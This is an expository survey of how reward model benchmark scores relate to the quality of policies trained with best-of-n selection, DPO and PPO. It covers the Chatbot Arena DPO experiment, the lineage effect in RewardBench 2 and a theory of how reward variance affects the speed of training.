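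The three judges started from the same 30-billion-parameter model. One was trained by reinforcement learning on whether its verdicts were correct. The other two were trained by self-distillation, in which a model imitates the judgments it would write if it could see a person's reasons for preferring one response. One of these two did so only at selected positions in the text.

| Judge's training | Average of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench chat | Win rate of selected responses |
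|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 80.3% | 74.1% | 55.6% |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 76.7% | 61.2% |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 82.5% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The first two judges have almost the same benchmark average, but the win rates of their selections differ by 5.6 points. The chat scores rank all three judges in the same order as the win rates. This fits the pattern that scores in a related domain predict better than an overall score, but three judges is a very small sample.

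The tournament tests whether a judge can find good responses among those the policy already writes. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out policy updates. In GRPO, each round of judging would make the kinds of response the judge ranks highly more common in the next round, including any it overrates. The ranking below first place would also matter, because GRPO changes the probability of every response in the group, while the tournament keeps only the winner. Selecting one response out of eight moves the policy by at most 1.2 nats of KL divergence, and a full training run can move it much further.

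## Models trained with DPO and compared by human voters

Choosing the best of several responses doesn't change a policy's weights. To test reward models' preferences as training data, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, each on pairs labeled by a different reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then voted on the copies' answers, and the votes determined which reward model had produced the best policy.

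The team chose popular, recent, general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from a general-knowledge test and 500 from the MATH training set. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and all nine reward models scored them. For each prompt, the team used each reward model's top-ranked response as the chosen response and drew a random rank for the rejected one, using the same rank for every reward model. If the draw was 9, each reward model's ninth-ranked response was the rejected one in its training set. The nine training sets therefore differed only in how the reward models ranked the responses.

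From September 10 to 16, 2024, the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models competed only against one another. The 12,190 votes come to about 2,000 comparisons per model and 190 per pair of models. On the Arena's rating scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The last two columns of the table give each reward model's pairwise accuracy on the two halves of PPE.

| Reward model that labeled the pairs | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval | PPE human preference | PPE correctness |
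|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 61% |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 61% |
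| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 61% |

The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, so voters would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. That advantage is modest in any one conversation, but it is three quarters of the gap between the starting model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large and scored 1228.

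Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, including the one trained with Nemotron, by far the largest reward model in the experiment. Training brought these four no detectable benefit, but it may not have made them worse, since their intervals all overlap with the starting model's. The intervals separate the top four policies from the bottom four, with the ArmoRM policy between the two groups. The order within each group is uncertain.

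These intervals cover only the randomness of the votes. The team trained one policy per reward model, so any random variation between training runs appears as a difference between reward models. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version, and without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of that gap would recur.

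A preference for long answers could also have shaped the ranking, but the top five policies kept their order when Frick and colleagues recalculated the ratings to remove the influence of length and Markdown formatting. The winner's lead over the starting model shrank from 38 points to 32. The gap between InternLM2-7B's policy, which finished third, and Nemotron's, which finished last, went from 32 points to 31. These two evaluators differed most when visitors preferred the shorter of two responses in PPE. Nemotron agreed with the visitors 62.7% of the time, the highest rate of the nine evaluators, and InternLM2-7B agreed 45.8% of the time, the lowest.

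### What DPO takes from a reward model

DPO learns from the order of two responses, and in this recipe every pair includes the top-ranked response, so the errors that matter are those that put the wrong response on top. A reward model that ranks the worst of 16 responses first and orders the other 15 perfectly gets 105 of the 120 possible pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but every training pair it produces is backward. If a second reward model always ranks the best response first and orders the rest at random, all its training pairs are correct, even though its accuracy is only about 56%.

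Smaller mistakes at the top of the ranking do less damage. If a reward model picks the third-best response as the preferred one, the pair is still in the right order for 13 of the 15 ranks the rejected response could have. With the same mistake, best-of-n would always return the third-best response.

DPO ignores the sizes of the scores, but developers often use them to decide which pairs to keep. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained 84 policies on differently built pairs and found that pairs with small score gaps worked poorly. The best results mostly came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the average score with a rejected one two below. This beat the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Frick and colleagues' method sometimes pairs the highest-scoring response with the second-highest, so some of its pairs probably taught the policy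 little.

None of those 84 policies did worse than its starting point, unlike the four in the Arena test. But *Finding the Sweet Spot* started from models fine-tuned only on example answers, while the Arena test started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, leaving less to gain.

During training, the pairs stop counting equally. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term *DPO margin* for the quantity

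$$g = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

which measures how far the policy has moved toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Differentiating the DPO loss shows that each pair pulls on the weights in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta g)$. This is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when $g$ is zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Frick and colleagues used, it falls to 0.27 for a pair with a margin of 10 and rises to 0.73 for a pair with a margin of −10.

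An isolated wrong label gains influence as training proceeds because the policy keeps moving away from it. However, isolated errors push the policy in different directions and partly cancel. A bias shared by thousands of pairs, such as a preference for apologies, does not cancel in this way. The policy learns the bias, and those pairs then lose influence because the policy already fits them.

Because the responses are fixed, the policy can't search for new ones that the reward model overrates. In the earlier best-of-n example, a flaw affecting one response in 1,000 made selection from 1,000 responses worse than a random pick. With 16 responses per prompt, the same flaw would spoil about 1.6% of the training pairs. This protection is weaker in online DPO, the subject of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), because the policy keeps writing new responses during training and a judge labels them.

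*RS-DPO* (2024) offers some direct evidence that DPO is less sensitive than PPO to the quality of the reward model. It compared two reward models with the same architecture, one trained on much less preference data. Switching to the weaker one hurt PPO noticeably more than it hurt a method that uses DPO on pairs with a large enough score gap. With only two reward models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

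### Why RewardBench pointed the wrong way

Among the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results, so voters tended to prefer the policies trained with lower-scoring reward models. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for PPE's own measures. The simplest of these, accuracy on all the human votes, has a correlation of 0.71, calculated from the table above.

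*Libra* (2025), which introduces a reward model for mathematics, lists RewardBench scores for four of the nine reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3%, Nemotron 92.0%, ArmoRM 90.4% and InternLM2-20B 90.2%. Of the policies trained with these four, only ArmoRM's scored above the starting model. Skywork's model agreed with Arena visitors on 56.6% of pairs, less than the 59.8% achieved by always preferring the longer response.

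All nine reward models scored high on RewardBench, so the experiment can't show whether the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones. It probably does, judging by the deliberately weakened models that Malik and colleagues tested on its successor. Among models with similarly high scores, small advantages unrelated to training can determine the ranking.

*Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Wang, 2025) describes two possible sources of such advantages. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen and rejected solutions mark their final answers in different formats, so a reward model can pick the right one without checking the reasoning. Many of the Chat Hard labels come from GPT-4, and this favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. Wang puts the benchmark's real ceiling at around 95% and thinks pushing scores higher is likely to be counterproductive.

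Safety may also contribute to the mismatch between RewardBench scores and human votes. It is one of RewardBench's four main categories, but Frick and colleagues removed unsafe prompts from the training data. A reward model could therefore rank higher on RewardBench by judging refusals well, even though that skill would almost never apply to the training data.

### PPE's advantage on its own platform

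PPE had an advantage in this comparison because PPE's human preference half, most of the training prompts and all the final votes came from Chatbot Arena. A benchmark built from the same site's votes should predict its visitors' preferences better than one built from older academic datasets. That is useful to developers whose users resemble Arena visitors, but a developer of, say, a medical assistant can't tell from this result which benchmark to trust.

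The winning reward models are also connected to the benchmark. Frick and three other members of the PPE team, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu, helped create Athene-70B, released in July 2024. Wang notes that it is unclear whether the Athene reward model was trained on data from the same distribution as PPE. If it was, its high PPE score and its success with Arena voters could both come from training on Arena-like data. Wang has a stake too, as lead author of the work behind the Nemotron reward model that finished last.

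Without the two Athene models, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Removing the two best performers weakens almost any correlation by narrowing the range, so the drop doesn't prove that the link is spurious. But there is little evidence that PPE can rank reward models made by other developers.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one starting model and one algorithm. They warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model and carries a greater risk of overoptimization.

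### Later tests of reward model choice

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison with a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and without human voters. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and an evaluator labeled one chosen and the other rejected. The team kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences.

One of the evaluators used a checklist for each prompt, with questions such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?" A 72-billion-parameter judge scored each item, with help from a short program if code could check the item. This evaluator scores much lower on RewardBench than the two reward models in the next table, mainly because it got only 71.4% on safety.

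| Source of the labels | RewardBench average | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InFoBench | Arena-Hard (style-controlled) | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork 27B | 94 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 90 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 83 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

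On the first three tests, which measure whether a policy follows detailed instructions, the policies rank in the reverse order of their reward models' RewardBench scores. On the last two, which use a language model to grade open-ended answers, the policy trained with Skywork's reward model ranks first. A year earlier, the same reward model had brought no measurable gain with Arena voters, though that experiment used a different starting model and built its preference pairs differently.

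The 72-billion-parameter judge also labeled pairs without a checklist. Those labels helped far less, and the policy trained on them scored below the starting model on four of the five measures in the table. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the checklists, and not only from the judge's size.

Two examples from the study suggest why. Asked to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the policy wrote one correct translation and one string of gibberish in several languages. The judge without a checklist tied them at 100 points. Skywork's model scored the correct translation 25.5 points higher, but it also put a gap of 25.1 points between two good sentences containing the word "dense". A filter that keeps pairs with large gaps would treat these two pairs alike, and DPO would start by giving the arbitrary preference between good sentences the same weight as the preference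 for Spanish over gibberish.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) compared a policy trained on labels from its own specialized 32-billion-parameter judge with one trained on GPT-4o's labels. Each judge compared 16 responses per prompt in a knockout tournament. The specialized judge's policy scored 7.79 on AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language assistants, and the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 7.68. GPT-4o graded the test, so any bias toward its own preferences should have worked against the specialized judge's policy, but the difference is small.

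In mathematics, benchmark accuracy has predicted DPO results well. *Libra* had seven evaluators mark four answers to each training problem as right or wrong, without seeing the solution. It then paired answers marked right with answers marked wrong to train two reasoning policies, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition. Evaluators that were more accurate on the paper's own benchmark, Libra Bench, consistently led to better policies. Training with the most accurate evaluator raised the larger policy's score on AIME 2025 from 30.7% to 35.4%.

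The benchmark counts allow an estimate of how an evaluator's accuracy affects the pairs it produces. The best evaluator, which was 81.7% accurate, accepted 473 of 1,870 wrong answers and rejected 208 of 1,870 right ones. With an equal mix of right and wrong answers and independent errors, 68% of its pairs would rank a right answer above a wrong one and 3% would do the opposite. The rest would contain two right or two wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, which was 69.1% accurate, 48% of pairs would be correct and 9% backward. Correct pairs would outnumber backward ones by about 24 to 1 for the best evaluator and 5 to 1 for GPT-4.1.

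Libra Bench was tested on an easier prediction task than RewardBench was in the Arena experiment. It takes many of its problems from the same two AIME editions that the team used to test the policies, and whether an answer is right doesn't depend on taste. The evaluators also differed more. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model was 55.1% accurate on Libra Bench, barely better than guessing and almost 27 points behind the best evaluator. On PPE's human preference half, only ten points separated the first of the nine reward models from the last.

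## Online reinforcement learning with reward models of different rank

In online reinforcement learning, a mistake in the reward model's scores can affect everything the policy writes afterward. Few groups have paid for enough training runs to compare more than a handful of reward models. Their results suggest that terrible reward models produce bad policies, but that among decent ones a higher benchmark score is associated with little improvement in the policy and sometimes with a worse one.

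### Two experiments from 2024

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tulu 2 13B, an Ai2 model built on Llama 2, with PPO under four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one reward model learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses on several qualities, and the other learned from UltraFeedback plus five more datasets. Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.8 on 11 tests and solved 46.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

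| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

All four reward models improved the policy by about five or six points, and the resulting policies differed by only 1.2 points. The 13B mixture model scored almost 19 points higher on RewardBench than the 13B UltraFeedback model but produced a slightly worse policy. Best-of-16 was a better guide than RewardBench in one respect, since it ranked first the reward model that produced the best PPO policy.

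The policies differed more on individual tests than on average. The best policy's lead came mostly from GSM8K, while the policy trained with the 70B mixture reward model was about five points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, which uses open-ended requests. Ivison and colleagues also found that longer training kept raising AlpacaEval results while GSM8K and IFEval results fell. Which reward model is better can therefore depend on the test and on when training stops.

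Changing the prompts sometimes mattered more than changing the reward model. The policy scored as high as 62% on GSM8K when it was trained with the 70B reward models and GSM8K's own training questions as prompts. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse mathematics results with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Ivison and colleagues also compared two prompt sets using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a 70B reward model. Switching to the set with more mathematics and programming prompts lowered the final average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the policy's starting average of 61.3. Both runs used the same type of reward model, so its benchmark score couldn't have predicted the difference.

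In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for between two and several thousand steps, which gave accuracies of 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. They then ran PPO, stopping a run if the KL divergence passed a threshold. For all three tasks and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

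Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. They looked at the rewards to explain why moderately accurate reward models produced better policies, but the pattern differed by task. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, the best model's rewards were higher but less varied, and for completeness they were lower but more varied.

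The evidence for the paradox is thin. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, and they picked the best policies from many combinations of reward model and training length. A range has many middling reward models but only one that is most accurate. If accuracy had no effect and they had tested 20 reward models, the most accurate would have produced the best policy one time in 20. The three independent reward models that scored the finished policies could also easily misjudge small differences between them. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, each less than a point above the best reward model used in training. The experiment does show that maximizing accuracy brought no visible benefit, which agrees with Ivison and colleagues.

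### Seventeen reward models and one policy

RewardBench 2 (2025) reports the largest comparison on a standard benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO under 17 reward models of their own. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. They compared the results with Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 had trained from the same starting point with DPO and which averages 60.3.

Most of the reward models started from the Tulu 3 8B series, and three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each was trained on Ai2's 270,000 Tulu preferences, Skywork's 80,000 preferences, or both. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data.

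| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu, trained on Tulu preferences or both sets | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From Tulu, with labels deliberately swapped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Tulu, trained on Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

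At the bottom of the scale, benchmark scores predicted policy quality. The reward model that scored 6.1 severely degraded the policy, and one that scored 21.9, slightly worse than guessing, left it about as good as before. Above that, nine reward models whose benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points produced policies within 1.2 points of one another, all close to the DPO model. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

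Even the 1.2 points may be noise. Two of the nine reward models have the same listed starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Two of the Llama-based reward models also match each other on these settings, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8.

The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three spoiled ones. The negative correlation comes more from the gap between the groups than from any trend within them, since the correlation among the nine models on the plateau is only −0.26.

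The flatness may come partly from how Malik and colleagues measured the policies. They report each run's best intermediate checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed stable. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing runs, the choice of checkpoint reversed the ranking of two policies. The policy trained with a judge that had received extra training peaked at a rating of 803, higher than the peak with the same judge without that training. By step 460, it had fallen to 501, while the other policy was at 542.

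The nine policies may also have reached a ceiling. They all ended up near the DPO model, which had learned from the same Tulu preferences, so the limit could lie in those preferences or in what this kind of training can do for an 8-billion-parameter model. Some tests hardly respond to preference training. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, scores for factual knowledge stayed within a point of one another. Malik and colleagues did not test for a ceiling, which would require a policy or a set of tests with more room for improvement. A ceiling would help reconcile their result with the simulation by Wen and colleagues, where more accurate reward models tended to train better policies with PPO. That simulation scored policies by the gold reward, which can keep rising after scores on ordinary tests have leveled off.

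### The lineage effect

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, all based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were among the least useful for PPO. The best of them scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 and chose the best answers in best-of-16 sampling. But PPO training with it changed the policy's score by only 0.4 points, and a deliberately spoiled reward model that scored 42.0 on the benchmark did better.

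Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to *lineage*, the base model and training stages behind a model. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same Llama base model, but Ai2 did the later training for Tulu and Meta did it for Llama Instruct. Reward models built from a later Tulu 3 model, which had been through reinforcement learning, worked as well as those built from the policy's own starting point.

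Seven of the runs used reward models trained at the same learning rate for one pass through the data, so comparing them can separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data.

| Reward model's starting model | Preferences | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
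| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the data held constant, switching the reward model from Tulu to Llama raised its benchmark score by 4 to 10 points and lowered the policy's score by 3 to 6. Changing the data had a smaller effect. Training only on Skywork's preferences, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, lowered the policy's score by one or two points, and adding the Tulu preferences eliminated the drop. That drop is not much larger than the noise between matching runs, but the second Skywork-only reward model did even worse.

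Other benchmarks would have misled a developer in the same way. On the first RewardBench, the five reward models with a different lineage or only Skywork data score between 87.1 and 89.3, while the nine on the plateau score between 76.2 and 85.9. Yet all five produced worse policies than the nine. RM-Bench and the correctness half of PPE also rank the three Llama-based models highest, but the human preference half of PPE barely separates them from the best of the others.

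Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to take the recipe of a top-ranked reward model, meaning its data and training settings, and apply it to a model from the policy's own lineage instead of using the finished checkpoint. This can improve the policy even when it lowers the benchmark score. In the table, the Tulu version of the "both" recipe scored 4 or 5 points lower on the benchmark than the Llama-based models, but its policy was 4.6 to 5.9 points better. The plateau limits the value of the advice, though, because within the Tulu lineage the recipe with the highest benchmark score produced no better a policy than much lower-ranked ones. Choosing the right starting model therefore seems to matter more than choosing the best recipe.

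### Possible causes

Malik and colleagues established the effect but did not find its cause. All 17 reward models use the same tokenizer as the policy, so a tokenizer mismatch can't explain the failures. Reward models with different score ranges may also need different KL penalties, so the team repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05. The gap remained, which makes a poor choice of penalty a less likely explanation, though they tried only one other value.

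Whether a reward model was trained on the policy's own responses can't be the whole explanation either. The Tulu preferences include responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, yet a Llama-based reward model trained on them produced a policy three or four points worse than Tulu-based reward models did.

Another possibility is that reward models favor responses from their own base models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked its own base model's responses somewhat higher than the other families did, even when the training data were the same. During PPO, a Llama-based reward model with this preference could push a Tulu policy toward Llama's style without making its answers more correct. The preference would do less harm in best-of-16, where Tulu generates all the candidates, which is consistent with the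 Llama-based models' good best-of-16 results. But the team measured the preference separately and did not check whether the policies had drifted toward Llama's style.

The policy's responses also change during training, moving away from the starting policy's responses that the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the standard method of fitting a reward model is therefore sound only for the first policy update, and that even unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't guarantee the best policy. Repeatedly correcting the reward model for this shift, without new labels, led to a higher final reward, while ordinary PPO stagnated. The shift could explain the lineage effect if a reward model from the policy's own family stays accurate for longer as the policy changes. Nobody appears to have measured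 that in the 17 runs.

Differences in reward variance, which Razin and colleagues emphasize, could also contribute, but Malik and colleagues don't report the variance for their 17 reward models.

### Results with other policies

Later experiments provide clearer evidence for a weak link between benchmark scores and policy quality than for the lineage effect. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used PPO to train four policies with each of five existing reward models. The table shows the change in each policy's average score across 20 tests.

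| Reward model | Built on | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | InternLM2 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork 8B | Llama 3.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork 27B | Gemma 2 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM 72B | Qwen2.5 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

Reward models did not consistently work best with policies from their own family. There is a hint of a family effect in the InternLM2 reward models, which produced their largest gains on InternLM3. But Skywork's 8B model, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, helped that policy slightly less than the Gemma-based and Qwen-based reward models did. The two best reward models were also the same for all four policies, with WorldPM first and Skywork's 27B model second.

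The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Dou and colleagues started from policies that had already gone through preference training, and their reward models also differ in size and data. A Llama-based version of WorldPM might have improved the Llama policy by more than 2.3 points. Dou and colleagues' results do show that reward models from another lineage don't always fail, since such models brought gains in most combinations.

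RewardBench scores predicted policy quality fairly well here. The benchmark ranks Skywork's two models above the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, and training with the Skywork models produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. In the Chatbot Arena experiment with DPO, RewardBench scores had predicted the wrong result. The two experiments measured policy quality differently, since Arena visitors voted on open-ended answers while many of the 20 tests have fixed answers.

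Dou and colleagues also introduced reward models called POLAR, which compare a response with a reference answer. They first learn to tell whether two responses came from the same model and then learn from human rankings. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.7 when trained with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. With Qwen2.5 7B as the policy, the gap was only half a point. Versions that skipped the first stage of training stayed competitive at predicting preferences but produced policies two to three points worse. The researchers concluded that preference tests don't capture everything that makes a reward model useful in training. The reference answers give POLAR an advantage over ordinary reward models, so its larger gains provide little evidence about lineage.

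A tiny difference in benchmark score can also go with very different results, depending on the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* continued training Skywork's 8B reward model with a new method, which raised its RewardBench score from 93.1 to 93.6. PPO with the original and the new version then gave these averages over eight tests, recalculated from the individual scores because the printed averages don't match them:

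| Policy | Before PPO | Original reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |

With the new reward model, one policy scored more than seven points higher on average than with the original, and the other scored half a point lower. Most of the seven-point difference came from two tests. On a trivia test, the policy scored 72.0% with the new reward model and 49.0% with the original, and on a reading test it scored 83.3% and 53.9%. On the other six tests, the two versions of the policy were about one point apart. Before PPO, the policy had scored only 32.6% on the trivia test. Training is unlikely to have taught it that much trivia, so a change in how it phrased its answers may account for some of the gain. The original reward model brought no average gain to the Llama policy, though both were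 built from the same starting model, so sharing a starting model is evidently not enough to ensure a gain.

The plateau and the lineage effect were both found with PPO, but the weak link between accuracy and improvement also appears with other algorithms. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found it with RLOO and saw similar results with GRPO. The study also tested whether the link is weak because benchmarks may include responses that the policy would almost never write, where errors should have little effect on training. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions. The choice of data made a clearer difference, as accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the policy's improvement markedly worse than accuracy on the training prompts did. A developer with reliable labels for even a sample of those prompts would therefore have a better guide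 than the leaderboard, though still a weak one.

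## Theory of why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

In online training, more accurate reward models have often produced no better policies than less accurate ones, even when researchers measured accuracy on the training prompts. One explanation is reward variance, the spread of the scores a reward model gives, which accuracy does not measure. Razin and colleagues proved theorems about how reward variance affects training speed and tested them on language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The theory concerns how fast training raises the gold reward more than the level it finally reaches.

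### One ranking, different spreads

In symbols, the accuracy of a reward model $r$ on a prompt $x$, measured against the gold reward $r_G$, is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = P_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]$$

The tester chooses $D$, the source of the response pairs. Accuracy is on-policy when the policy generated the pairs and off-policy when other models did. Public leaderboards report off-policy accuracy because their responses were fixed before the developer's policy existed.

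The reward variance for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. A response that the policy almost never generates has little effect on the variance, even if its score is extreme.

Suppose three reward models score the four answers about the Moon between −1 and 1. All three rank the answers correctly, from the clear explanation (A) down to the claim that the Moon does not rotate (D).

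| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Variance if the policy writes all four equally often | Variance if it writes A 1% of the time and the others 33% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Only A stands out | 0.9 | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.9 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Compressed | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

All three are 100% accurate, but their variances differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Their ranking by variance also depends on the policy. The model that singles out A has the highest variance for a policy that often writes A, but it gives nearly the same score to almost every output from a policy that rarely writes A.

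### From a small spread to a small gradient

The policy gradient is the change in the weights that would raise the average score fastest. It is easiest to calculate for a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for every possible response. A higher logit makes the response more probable. The gradient for the logit of response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

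where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Each response's pull on the policy is therefore its probability times its advantage. When the policy writes all four Moon answers equally often, the evenly spaced model pulls A's logit upward with a strength of 0.225, and the compressed model with a strength of 0.0075.

Squaring these pulls and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient. Since no probability exceeds 1,

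$$\|\nabla\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}[r]$$

The norm of the gradient is at most the square root of the reward variance. In a real language model, responses share weights, which complicates the algebra, but low variance still makes the gradient small.

Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly and training stays slow. The KL penalty doesn't speed training up either, because it only pulls the policy back toward its starting point.

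### Three theorems

Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average gold reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; c\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

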